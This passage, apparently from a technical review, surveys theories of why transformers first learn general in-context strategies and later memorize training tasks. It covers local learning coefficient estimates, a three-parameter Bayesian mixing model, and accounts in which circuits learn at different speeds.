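Even perfect LLC estimates would show only which solutions a Bayesian posterior gives more weight. The LLC can explain transient ridge only if it also influences gradient-based training, and most of the evidence on whether it does comes from other kinds of networks. Most of the LLC studies also come from overlapping teams that include the mathematician Daniel Murfet, so independent replications would be valuable.

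The measurements are useful only if LLC estimates capture a real property of large networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by compressing language models. They reasoned that a network that uses fewer digits of its weights to fit the data should tolerate more compression before its loss rises by a given amount.

In their theory, a sender transmits a rounded version of the model, then the data set in a code based on that model's predictions. Finer rounding shortens the encoded data but lengthens the description of the model. The best compromise with $n$ examples allows an excess loss of about $1/n$. The weights within that tolerance occupy a volume of about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$, so specifying the model takes a code length of about $\lambda\log n$, which is also the complexity term in the free energy. The proof assumes that the data come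 from a finite set of symbols and that the model can match their distribution exactly, but neither assumption holds for regression with real-valued outputs.

Urdshals and colleagues then compared LLC estimates with compressibility in the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher LLCs were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This makes it more plausible that the estimates measure a real property of transformers, but it doesn't show that training tends toward a low LLC. Compressing the regression models in the same way would be a useful check on the levelling-off above 32 tasks, because compression doesn't rely on Langevin sampling.

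Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Gradient training thus seems to favour simpler solutions, to a degree that depends on the optimizer. The Bayesian posterior has no learning rate, so a full theory of training would need something the free energy formula leaves out. In the regression runs, the rising learning rate could itself push the LLC down.

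Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is a more direct test because it manipulates the LLC. The training data contain no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so those strings can test which rule a model has learned. The model rejects them if it checks nesting and accepts them if it counts brackets.

Wang and Murfet created two new training sets by adding near misses. One type is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The other has almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They estimated the LLCs of 15 existing models on each data set and trained 100 new models on each.

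| Training data | LLC compared with the original data | Mean test accuracy of new models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| With almost nested strings | Higher for the nesting rule, about the same for counting | 0.4% |
| With almost equal strings | Lower for both rules, especially nesting | 49.7% |

With almost nested strings added, all 100 models learned to count, as predicted, and the LLC changed as planned. Adding almost equal strings made both rules simpler, nesting much more than counting, although it was meant to make counting more complex. The models still shifted towards nesting, as the difference between the two LLCs would suggest, but the method had not correctly predicted how the data would change that difference.

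These results support a link between the LLC and the solution that training finds. But both bracket rules have the same loss, so the experiment tests only the complexity term. The explanation of transient ridge also depends on the balance between loss and complexity changing over time, which a comparison of final models can't show.

Chen and colleagues studied the order of solutions in their network that compresses six numbers into two. They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. The reverse need not hold, since the posterior moves from the pentagon solution to the hexagon solution but training does not.

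Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis with two sets of runs. In one, they started training near a four-sided solution with high loss, so that the network would pass through several other solutions as its loss fell. In the other, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples. In both sets, solutions with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs. Some estimates for very degenerate solutions were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, though the researchers say the ordering was still correct.

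The hypothesis concerns which moves occur, not when. All these runs used 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favor the hexagon over the pentagon, but the runs that progressed furthest ended at a variant of the pentagon. This variant outputs a constant for the input that the pentagon ignores, which lowers the loss by 0.00694 and raises the LLC by 1.5. Based on these two differences alone, the posterior would favor the variant over the ordinary pentagon only above about 1,600 examples, yet training moved from the pentagon to the variant with 1,000. The number of training steps can therefore play a role similar to the number of examples, but we can't convert one into the other.

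In transient ridge, the move from ridge to dMMSE is consistent with the hypothesis if dMMSE has the higher LLC. The late fall in the LLC may be a counterexample, because a posterior normally moves towards higher LLCs as data accumulate. It counts against the hypothesis only if the collapse of the weights is a move between two distinct solutions, and it is unclear whether it is.

Two more recent models connect Bayesian or statistical theories to training without using the LLC. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, a theory from statistical mechanics accurately describes the state that gradient training approaches after a very long time. In ten dimensions, the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. These results support using an equilibrium theory for the end of training, but they don't establish that training moves through solutions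 in the same order as a posterior does as data accumulate.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) addresses that order in a model of documents about different topics. A general in-context solution appears first and later gives way to one specialized to the training topics. Only the amount of data needed to specialize depends on the number of topics, so the general solution lasts longer as task diversity grows. That amount is proportional to the number of topics for an ideal Bayesian learner, but grows with the square of that number for a standard method that reconstructs the topics from simple statistics of the text. Trained transformers follow the Bayesian scaling. This is evidence that gradient training can match a Bayesian prediction about when specialization happens, although the general solution in this problem is linear in the word counts and much simpler than ridge regression.

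## Predicting behaviour as a weighted mix of two strategies

The Bayesian account of Carroll and colleagues predicts which solution comes first, but not when a model switches to the other or what it outputs during the switch. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to predict both. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and general predictors, and derive a formula for each predictor's weight at a given training step and task diversity $M$. The formula doesn't use the network's parameters.

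### Rational analysis at two levels

The approach comes from rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. Researchers explain behaviour by working out what an ideal learner would do, given its environment, goal and computational limits. For a neural network, the environment is the training data, the goal is a low loss, and the limits come from the architecture and the optimizer.

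Wurgaft and colleagues apply Bayesian inference at two levels, so they call their model hierarchical. Within a sequence, each predictor infers the task from the examples, using its own prior over tasks. Over the course of training, a second posterior shifts between the two predictors. The predicted output is their average under this second posterior:

$$\hat{y} = p\,\hat{y}^{\,\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,\hat{y}^{\,\text{gen}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

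We call $p$ the memorizing share rather than a weight, to avoid confusion with the network's weights. The number $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor. The share is 5% at $\eta = -3$, 50% at zero and 95% at $\eta = 3$.

This view also affects whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called the general solution non-Bayesian, but Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this depends on the assumed prior. A learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors can be fully Bayesian and still choose the general solution, as long as the evidence for the memorizing solution is weak.

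### The odds formula

After $N$ training steps, the log odds are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\bigr).$$

The parameters $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have nothing to do with the symbols of the same name in the LLC estimator.

**The evidence term.** $\Delta L$ is the general predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. If the loss is a negative log likelihood, an ideal Bayesian learner adds $\Delta L$ to the log odds with every sample. After $N$ samples, the evidence would be $N\,\Delta L$, as in the free energy formula.

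A network trained by gradient steps learns less from each sample than an ideal learner would, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace $N$ with an effective number of samples. They assume that after $N$ steps the loss exceeds its final value by a power-law term, $A/N^{\alpha}$. Adding up this excess over the run gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. They divide the total by the predictor's own loss, which they take as the amount an ideal learner gains from one update, and absorb the factors that don't depend on $N$ into $\gamma$. This makes $\gamma$ vary with $M$ and differ between the two predictors, because their losses do, but the model treats it as a constant.

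The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, so more complex predictors start with a lower probability. The exponent $\beta$ is meant to convert program length into a measure of how hard the predictor is to implement in a transformer.

No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate an upper bound. They bundle the Python code for a predictor with any data it needs, such as the table of training tasks, compress the bundle with four standard compression programs, and take the smallest result. Random task vectors hardly compress, so the memorizing predictor's estimate should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the table. The general predictor has no table, so its estimate stays the same however many training tasks there are.

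The losses and compressed sizes are computed in advance, which leaves three parameters to fit. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value of further training steps declines, $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts, and $\gamma$ sets the scale of the evidence.

### A run in numbers

In an invented example, the general predictor compresses to 10,000 bits and the memorizing predictor to 160,000. Raising these sizes to the power $\beta = 0.25$ gives 10 and 20, so the complexity penalty is $10\log 2 \approx 6.93$. With a loss gap of 0.01, $\gamma = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence after $N$ steps is $0.05\sqrt{N}$. The last column shows the prediction for a context in which the general predictor estimates a slope of 1.2 and the memorizing predictor a slope of 2.

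| Steps $N$ | Evidence | Log odds $\eta$ | Memorizing share $p$ | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 | −5.35 | 0.5% | 1.20 |
| 5,000 | 3.54 | −3.40 | 3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | −1.93 | 13% | 1.30 |
| 19,200 | 6.93 | 0 | 50% | 1.60 |
| 40,000 | 10.00 | 3.07 | 96% | 1.96 |
| 100,000 | 15.81 | 8.88 | 99.99% | 2.00 |

The penalty never changes during the run. The evidence grows until it exceeds the penalty, and the output moves from one predictor's estimate to the other's.

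The number of steps needed for even odds depends strongly on both exponents. With $\alpha = 0$, every step would count in full and the odds would be even after 139 steps. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty would be about 104,000, and even odds would take more than four trillion steps. Chen and colleagues' experiments left open how to convert training steps to examples. $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ provide that conversion, although their values come from a fit to the transformer rather than from theory.

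### Three settings and a measure of position

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on three problems, each with a finite set of training tasks.

| Setting | What the transformer sees | Memorizing predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Balls drawn from one of $M$ urns, each with its own mix of ball types | Averages the $M$ urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Counts each type drawn so far and adds one to every count |
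| Linear regression | Pairs $(x, y)$ from one of $M$ task vectors | dMMSE | Ridge |
| Classification | Noisy copies of labelled items, then an unlabelled copy of one of them | Recognizes the item and recalls its label, ignoring the context | Copies the labels of similar items in the context |

The transformers were small, with a width of 64, and most runs lasted 100,000 steps. Regression runs used 128 sequences per step, or 12.8 million over 100,000 steps, a tenth of the data in Raventós and colleagues' standard run.

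To locate a trained transformer $h$ between the two predictors, they measured its distance $d$ to each of them on sequences from the training tasks and combined the results into a relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,\text{gen}) - d(h,\text{mem})}{d(\text{gen},\text{mem})}\right).$$

The relative distance is 0 for a transformer that matches the general predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. If the predictors are one unit apart and the transformer is on the line between them, 0.3 units from the general one, its relative distance is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.3 - 0.7) = 0.3$.

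The relative distance doesn't show whether a transformer is on the line between the two predictors. A transformer that is off the line but five units from both has a relative distance of 0.5, the same as an equal mix. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1, for example when a regression model outputs a constant early in training, and Wurgaft and colleagues replace these with 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. They also report the absolute distances, which show that the transformers end up close to one predictor or the other under most conditions.

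The model can't apply from the first training step. At $N = 0$ it gives most of the weight to the general predictor whenever that predictor is simpler, which would mean that an untrained network already solves new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore start the comparison once some mix of the two predictors matches the transformer reasonably well. They set the cut-off by rule of thumb, allowing the mismatch to exceed its minimum by 10% of its range for regression and 20% for the other settings. As a result, the model covers the choice between the two predictors but not how the network learns the general one. In the regression runs of Carroll and colleagues, that stage alone took thousands of steps.

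### How well the mix fits

For each combination of context length, dimension and feed-forward width, Wurgaft and colleagues trained eleven transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks. The checkpoints from these runs form a map with training steps on one axis and task diversity on the other. The team fitted the three parameters on 80% of the points in each of the 72 maps and kept the other 20% for validation.

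| Setting | Match with the transformer's outputs, averaged over maps | Correlation between memorizing share and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The formula closely matched both the fitted and the held-out points. But the held-out points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate, not whether it can predict behaviour for a much longer run or a much larger task set.

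The $R^2$ for regression is also weaker evidence than it appears, because ridge and dMMSE give similar predictions on training tasks once the context contains more pairs than dimensions. Either alone would therefore explain much of the variance in the outputs. The correlation with relative distance is more informative because it concerns only where the transformer lies between the two. However, it isn't an independent check, because if a mix reproduces the outputs exactly, its memorizing share equals the relative distance.

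For urns and classification, Wurgaft and colleagues scale their error maps by the error of a predictor that always outputs the average of the task distribution, which is easy to beat. A stronger comparison is linear interpolation of algorithms, an earlier method that fits a separate mixing weight at every point of the map. It would need over 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps, and it can't predict a point it wasn't fitted to. The three-parameter model fits nearly as well, which is the best evidence that the mixing weight follows a simple rule.

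Removing any one of the parameters also made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the model penalizes complexity far too heavily, and without $\alpha$, it memorizes far too early. These tests show that the formula needs all three parameters, but they don't rule out that another smooth three-parameter formula, derived from different assumptions, would fit just as well.

The model failed only on three classification maps with 16-dimensional items, where transformers trained on few items memorized them immediately. The memorizing predictor was only slightly more accurate than the general one, too little to explain this, so memorizing a few items must have been much simpler for the transformer than comparing and copying. But the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the general predictor by five for these maps, which mostly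 repaired the fit. They disclose this adjustment, but it means that the complexity estimate was wrong in a case where complexity should have decided the outcome.

### Predictions about the transition

The formula also predicts the shape and timing of the transition, which Wurgaft and colleagues tested mainly on the urns. At a fixed $M$, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and it does. They fitted three free parameters separately for each run, so the result supports the predicted shape but provides little evidence about the predicted timing. Even at high $M$, the relative distance kept rising slowly, which they take as evidence against the claim that such models only move towards the general solution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by contrast, hypothesizes a critical diversity above which a model never memorizes.

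The formula fits the end of the curve less well. It predicts that the memorizing share approaches 100% whenever memorizing gives a lower loss, but at a constant learning rate the relative distance often levelled off well before that, for example with 256 urns. Wurgaft and colleagues suspected, by loose analogy with slow cooling in random sampling, that the learning rate has to fall for a network to settle into the best solution. Lowering it during training brought some models closer to the predicted curve, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared with 500 warm-up steps, in which the learning rate rises to its maximum, and disappeared with 5,000. Some longer runs levelled off again.

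Another prediction is that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary where the odds are even. The relative distance does curve most sharply there, but Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the curvature from fitted S-shaped curves, so the result partly follows from the shape they assumed.

**Transition time.** Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the step at which the two predictors have equal shares:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

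Adding tasks raises the numerator and shrinks the loss gap in the denominator. The exponent is greater than one, so it magnifies both effects. In the invented example, the exponent is 2. Suppose a larger task set raises the memorizing predictor's size from 160,000 to 810,000 bits and halves the loss gap. The penalty doubles and the evidence grows half as fast, so the transition takes sixteen times as many steps, about 307,000, although the table of tasks is only about five times as large.

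To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on increasing numbers of urns with a falling learning rate. They used 100,000 steps for up to 128 urns, two million for 256 and ten million for 512. The transition time did grow faster than the number of urns. The last two transitions came later than the formula predicted. They attribute this delay to the effect of the falling learning rate wearing off.

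Measured in training steps, the critical times of Carroll and colleagues rose only 5.7-fold as the number of tasks increased eightfold, from 16 to 128. But the learning rate was still rising at those times, and in terms of the learning rate summed over all steps, the increase is about 33-fold. The critical times also mark the start of the departure from ridge, not the halfway point. The two experiments therefore neither contradict nor confirm each other.

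**Layer width.** Wurgaft and colleagues also widened the feed-forward layers, and the wider transformers memorized larger task sets in the same number of steps. This agrees with Panwar and colleagues' finding that larger models forgot more when trained on 256 to 2,048 tasks. The formula has no term for width, so each width needs its own fit. The fitted $\beta$ falls exponentially as the layers get wider, which could mean that larger networks penalize complexity less, but the formula doesn't predict this trend.

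### Program length and the LLC

Wurgaft et al. and Carroll et al. both weigh the difference in loss between the two strategies against the difference in their complexity, and give the loss difference more weight as training goes on. However, they measure complexity in very different ways.

| | Compressed program length | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | An ideal predictor, written as code | The trained weights of a particular network |
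| Effect of the architecture | Only through the fitted exponent $\beta$ | Part of the definition |
| Penalty during training | Constant | Grows with $\log n$ |
| Memorizing very few tasks | About as complex as the general solution | Simpler than the general solution |
| Memorizing more and more tasks | Keeps rising | Levels off above 32 tasks in the regression runs |

The penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' derivation is constant because they assign prior probability to the set of all weights that compute a predictor exactly, and this probability doesn't depend on the data. The LLC penalty grows because singular learning theory also counts weights that compute the solution approximately, and more data rule out more of them. The approximate version is more realistic because a small transformer may have no weights that compute dMMSE exactly.

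Program length is more practical than the LLC because it gives a number for any predictor before training starts, even for dMMSE with 1,000 tasks, whose LLC is unknown. This is why the account based on program length makes quantitative predictions, while the account based on the LLC makes only qualitative ones.

The disadvantage appears at low $M$, where compression does not capture how simple it is for a transformer to memorize a few tasks. The classification maps that needed a correction are an example. In regression, the formula can still produce an early transition because the loss gap is large when there are few tasks.

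At higher $M$, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. With $\beta = 0.25$, as in the invented example, doubling a long program raises its penalized complexity by only about a fifth. With noisy LLC estimates, such a slow rise would be hard to distinguish from a plateau. Wurgaft and colleagues call the simple link between program length and implementation difficulty a crucial limitation, and suggest replacing it with an architecture-dependent measure such as the LLC.

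### What a close fit can explain

A formula can match a transformer's behaviour without identifying what causes it. This one assumes a preference for simplicity and a power law, and its three parameters are estimated from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Other causes could also produce an S-shaped drift from one predictor to the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues answer that the model's predictive power supports the abstraction behind it. They also argue that a rational analysis addresses a different question from a mechanistic one. Explanations based on particular circuits apply to particular problems, but the same transition occurs in all three settings. It occurs even in the urn setting, where a one-layer transformer never forms the circuit that researchers have used to explain the transition in classification. An explanation in terms of loss and complexity can cover all three settings.

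The model's generality counts in its favour, but the evidence would be more convincing if someone had varied complexity on its own, as Wang and Murfet did with the LLC in their bracket experiment. Raising $M$ changes both the loss gap and the program length, so their effects are hard to separate using the fits.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, come closer to such a test, although they designed their experiment for a different theory. They trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 regression tasks. The sets differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge regression and then memorized. When they reduced the kurtosis term to 0.3 times its usual size, memorization began later, and when they removed it, the transformer stayed general for the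 whole run.

Program length doesn't explain this delay. The altered sets were symmetric, so a program could store half of the vectors and obtain the rest by changing signs. If anything, that makes memorizing simpler, so the formula would predict an earlier transition. Within the model, only a smaller loss gap on the training tasks could produce the delay. The comparison shows at least that $M$ alone doesn't determine when a transformer memorizes.

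The fits also cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't show whether the same mix describes the transformer on new tasks. A mix in the outputs also doesn't imply two separate mechanisms inside the network. Singh et al. (2025) found competing strategies that share parts of their circuits, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Wurgaft and colleagues say they don't explain how gradient training carries out the tradeoff or how a network would combine two solutions when it makes a prediction. They suggest studying the dynamics of gradient descent and the network's circuits to find out.

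## Circuits that learn at different speeds

A circuit is a group of weights in a network that together carry out one computation. If one circuit in a transformer produces the general solution and another the memorizing one, the order in which the solutions appear depends on how fast each circuit forms. A general circuit that forms quickly determines the predictions at first, but a memorizing circuit that improves slowly can take over later if it lowers the loss further. Increasing the number of training tasks $M$ gives the memorizing circuit more to store, which should slow it but barely affect the general circuit. That would explain why the general solution lasts longer as $M$ grows.

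The circuit-speed account is about how gradient steps build the two solutions, while the accounts based on loss and complexity compare the solutions themselves. Its main evidence comes from classification and Markov chains.

### Stored labels replace the context

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on in-context classification. Each sequence has eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth image without one. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth. Every character keeps its label throughout training, so the model can succeed in two ways. It can find a matching image in the context and copy its label, which also works for unfamiliar labels, or it can memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

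Two tests distinguish these strategies. In one, the characters get new labels, 0 or 1, at random in each sequence, so only copying works. In the other, the queried character is missing from the context, so the model has to rely on memory. Copying appeared first and then faded, while memory slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. Training in an earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, so the decline did not appear. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

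Copying faded more slowly with more characters, much as ridge lasts longer with more tasks. It also faded more slowly in wider networks. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped memory but not copying. They infer that the two circuits compete for room in the network and that extra width reduces this competition.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, stopped the fading throughout training, but the fading returned when the penalty was too strong. Weight decay helped when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This fits earlier evidence that networks store facts in feed-forward layers.

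In regression, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge, so a network can reduce its loss by switching from ridge to dMMSE. Here, copying is enough to solve every training sequence, so it is puzzling that the network switches away from it. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying still has a slightly higher loss because attention never matches images perfectly and always puts some weight on the wrong ones. They left testing this idea to later work.

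### A gate between memory and context

A simple model shows when memory should win. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, combine two predictors. The first, $g$, stores a separate answer for every possible query $x$ and ignores the context. The second, $h$, outputs a weighted average of the labels in the context. A gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mixes them, and it can take a different value for each sequence $s$:

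$$f(s) = \alpha(s)\,g(x) + \bigl(1-\alpha(s)\bigr)\,h(s).$$

After $n$ examples of a particular query, the loss of the memorizing predictor $g$ on that query can come within about $\log n / n$ of the best possible loss. The context predictor can be accurate much earlier, but irrelevant labels in the context leave it with an error that more training doesn't remove. If the true labels have little noise, $g$ therefore has lower loss than the context predictor once $n$ is large enough. Because $n$ is counted separately for each query, the switch from the context predictor to memory comes early for common queries and may take a long time for rare ones.

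This argument assumes that the gate picks whichever predictor does better on new data. To connect it to training, Chan and colleagues use regret, which compares the loss a model accumulates while learning with the loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\bigl(f_i(s_i), y_i\bigr) - \min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\bigl(f(s_i), y_i\bigr).$$

Here $f_i$ is the model just before it trains on example $i$, so each term in the first sum measures performance on an example the model has not yet trained on. For many gradient methods, regret grows more slowly than $N$ under some technical conditions, so the average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of gate and predictors. Chan and colleagues prove that the regret of their whole model grows more slowly than $N$ if the same is true of the methods that train the gate and the memory.

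The guarantee concerns average loss, so it doesn't give the step at which the gate switches. It also doesn't settle what happens when both strategies could in theory do equally well, which is the case Singh and colleagues studied. Chan and colleagues found examples of that case where copying persisted. They also fine-tuned a language model, Gemini Nano 1, to memorize certain data and found that its in-context learning got worse.

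### How one circuit slows the other

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, work out the timing for a small network. They drew $M$ random vectors in 63 dimensions and gave each a random label, $+1$ or $-1$. Each sequence contained 100 of these vectors with their labels, then repeated one of them without its label. The model had one attention layer, which can find the earlier copy, and a feed-forward network, which can store the labels. It memorized the labels and failed on new vectors when $M$ was far below 10,000, but learned to copy the label from the sequence when $M$ was far above that.

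Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a simplified model in which the two circuits share no weights and their outputs add up. The general circuit has only two trainable numbers. One, $\beta$, sets how sharply attention focuses on the matching vector, and the other, $w$, sets how much the copied label counts. For a context of $K$ vectors, where $K$ is large, they change early in training as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{q}{K}\left(e^{\beta} - r w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{q}{K}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

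The factor $q$ is the average probability that the memorizing circuit alone assigns to the wrong label, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. At the start, the memorizing circuit performs at chance, so $q$ is 1/2. As the circuit learns the labels, $q$ falls towards zero and both rates fall with it. If the memorizing circuit learns all the labels before copying works, the general circuit never forms.

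The general circuit in turn slows memorizing, but only once copying works. Before then, the general circuit has barely reduced the loss, so memorizing goes ahead at full speed. Afterward, the gradient for memorizing shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-w}$, and memorizing becomes much slower. The two circuits compete even though they share no weights, because each learns from the loss that the other leaves.

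The equations also give the time that the general circuit takes to form. Suppose that the supply of vectors is unlimited, so there is nothing to memorize and $q$ stays at 1/2. If we ignore the term with $r$ and start from $w = 0$ and $\beta = \beta_0$, dividing one equation by the other gives $\beta = \beta_0 + w^2/2$. Putting this into the first equation and integrating until $w$ is large gives

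$$\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \frac{e^{\beta_0}}{2K}\,t_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{\text{gen}} = \sqrt{2\pi}\,K e^{-\beta_0}.$$

The formation time is proportional to the context length. Growth in $w$ and $\beta$ speeds up further growth, so accuracy on new vectors stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The formation time also depends exponentially on the random starting value $\beta_0$, so some runs take far longer than others.

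With a finite set of vectors, $q$ shrinks during training, and the general circuit forms only if enough error remains for long enough:

$$t_{\text{gen}} < I_M, \qquad I_M = 2\int_0^\infty q\,dt.$$

If the memorizing circuit is too small to store all the labels, $q$ never reaches zero and $I_M$ is infinite. The general circuit then always forms, and the memorizing circuit's capacity sets the threshold. If the memorizing circuit is large enough, $I_M$ is finite and the threshold depends on which circuit learns faster.

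Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward network by itself on 500 to 50,000 vectors to find out which case applies. $I_M$ was finite throughout and grew roughly as $M^{0.7}$. Since $t_{\text{gen}}$ grows in proportion to $K$, the threshold $M^*$ should follow

$$M^* \propto K^{1/0.7} \approx K^{1.43}.$$

Doubling the context length should therefore double the time copying takes to appear and raise the threshold about 2.7-fold. In the original transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41, and the median time to acquire copying grew linearly with context length, with about 100 runs at each length. The match in the exponent is strong evidence for this network because the 0.7 came from separate experiments without an attention layer.

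In a random context, one label is usually slightly more common, and the hidden label is slightly more likely to be that one. This weak clue pushes $w$ in the right direction at the start. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context equal numbers of both labels, which removes this clue, the threshold rose greatly and many more runs failed to learn copying, as the theory predicts.

The theory explains the fading of copying less generally, because it requires weight decay on the attention layer. After copying has formed, the loss is roughly

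$$s\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $s$ shrinks as the memorizing circuit improves. The best $w$ satisfies $w e^w = s/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it is about 5.2 when $s = 1$ and 0.57 when $s = 0.001$, so copying weakens as memory takes over its work. Without weight decay, $w$ keeps growing and copying stays. Ridge can fade even without weight decay, because moving to dMMSE lowers the training loss.

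### Circuits that share parts

The assumption that the circuits share no weights doesn't hold in every network. In their work on strategy coopetition (simultaneous cooperation and competition), Singh et al. trained a network with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input included two labelled images, drawn from 12,800 characters.

Here too, copying appeared and then faded, but the final strategy still used the context. Singh et al. tested this strategy on sequences that contained the right label without a matching image. The network chose correctly between the two labels in the context 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy was barely above chance when the right label was missing. It had memorized which label belongs to which character, but could use this knowledge only to pick a label from the context. dMMSE combines stored information with the context in a similar way.

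Copying takes both layers. The first passes information about each image to the label after it, and the second finds the label whose image matches the query and copies it to the output. In the final strategy, the second layer still finds a label and copies it, but the first layer no longer attends to the image. Singh et al. confirmed this by inserting the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. This hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints after the initial phase, so the switch from copying to memory must happen mainly in the first layer.

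The two strategies share a layer, so the slow one can help the fast one appear. Singh et al. trained a new network on data that only copying could solve, and its learning stalled for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a finished network, it learned quickly. The finished network had gone through a copying phase, so they repeated the test with second layers from a run whose data made copying impossible. These also helped, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run. Later ones had probably become too specialized.

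The order in which the circuits form still depends on how fast the network learns each one. When Singh et al. took a network that had fully learned the memorizing strategy and continued training it on the standard data, copying never appeared.

They summarize these effects in a small mathematical model that learns four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with targets marked by stars:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

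The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the table of all products of the vectors' entries, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. Both strategies need $b$ and $c$, but copying also needs $a$, while memorizing needs $d$. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, which represents their competition for the first layer. In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, so $d$ takes longer to learn. The offset $\mu$ makes copying slightly worse in the long run. During training, $a$ forms first, then disappears as $d$ forms.

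If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy persists. Singh et al. therefore designed an experiment in which copying would have no lasting disadvantage. In the standard data, the matching image in the context is usually a different drawing of the queried character. They replaced it with the identical drawing, which makes the match easier to find. Copying then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This supports the earlier suggestion that copying fades because attention matches different drawings imperfectly.

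### Four strategies on Markov chains

A network trained on Markov chains can memorize or generalize at different levels of detail. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 chains with ten symbols each. They describe the outputs as a mix of four algorithms whose shares change with training, context length and the number of chains, and this mix matched the transformers' probabilities almost exactly. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped after about 600 steps and then rose again, while the error on training chains did not rise. They attribute this to competition between the algorithms.

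*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces the circuits behind the same four strategies. Reddy is also an author, so this study is not fully independent of the work on classification.

| Predictor | What it takes from the sequence | What it predicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Crude general | How often each symbol occurs | Those frequencies, whatever the current symbol |
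| Full general | How often each symbol follows the current one | Those frequencies |
| Crude memorizing | Symbol frequencies, to identify the training chain | The chain's stored probabilities |
| Full memorizing | Pairs of neighbouring symbols, to identify the training chain | The chain's stored probabilities |

During training, the loss levels off near the losses of some of these predictors. Which plateaus appear depends on the number of chains.

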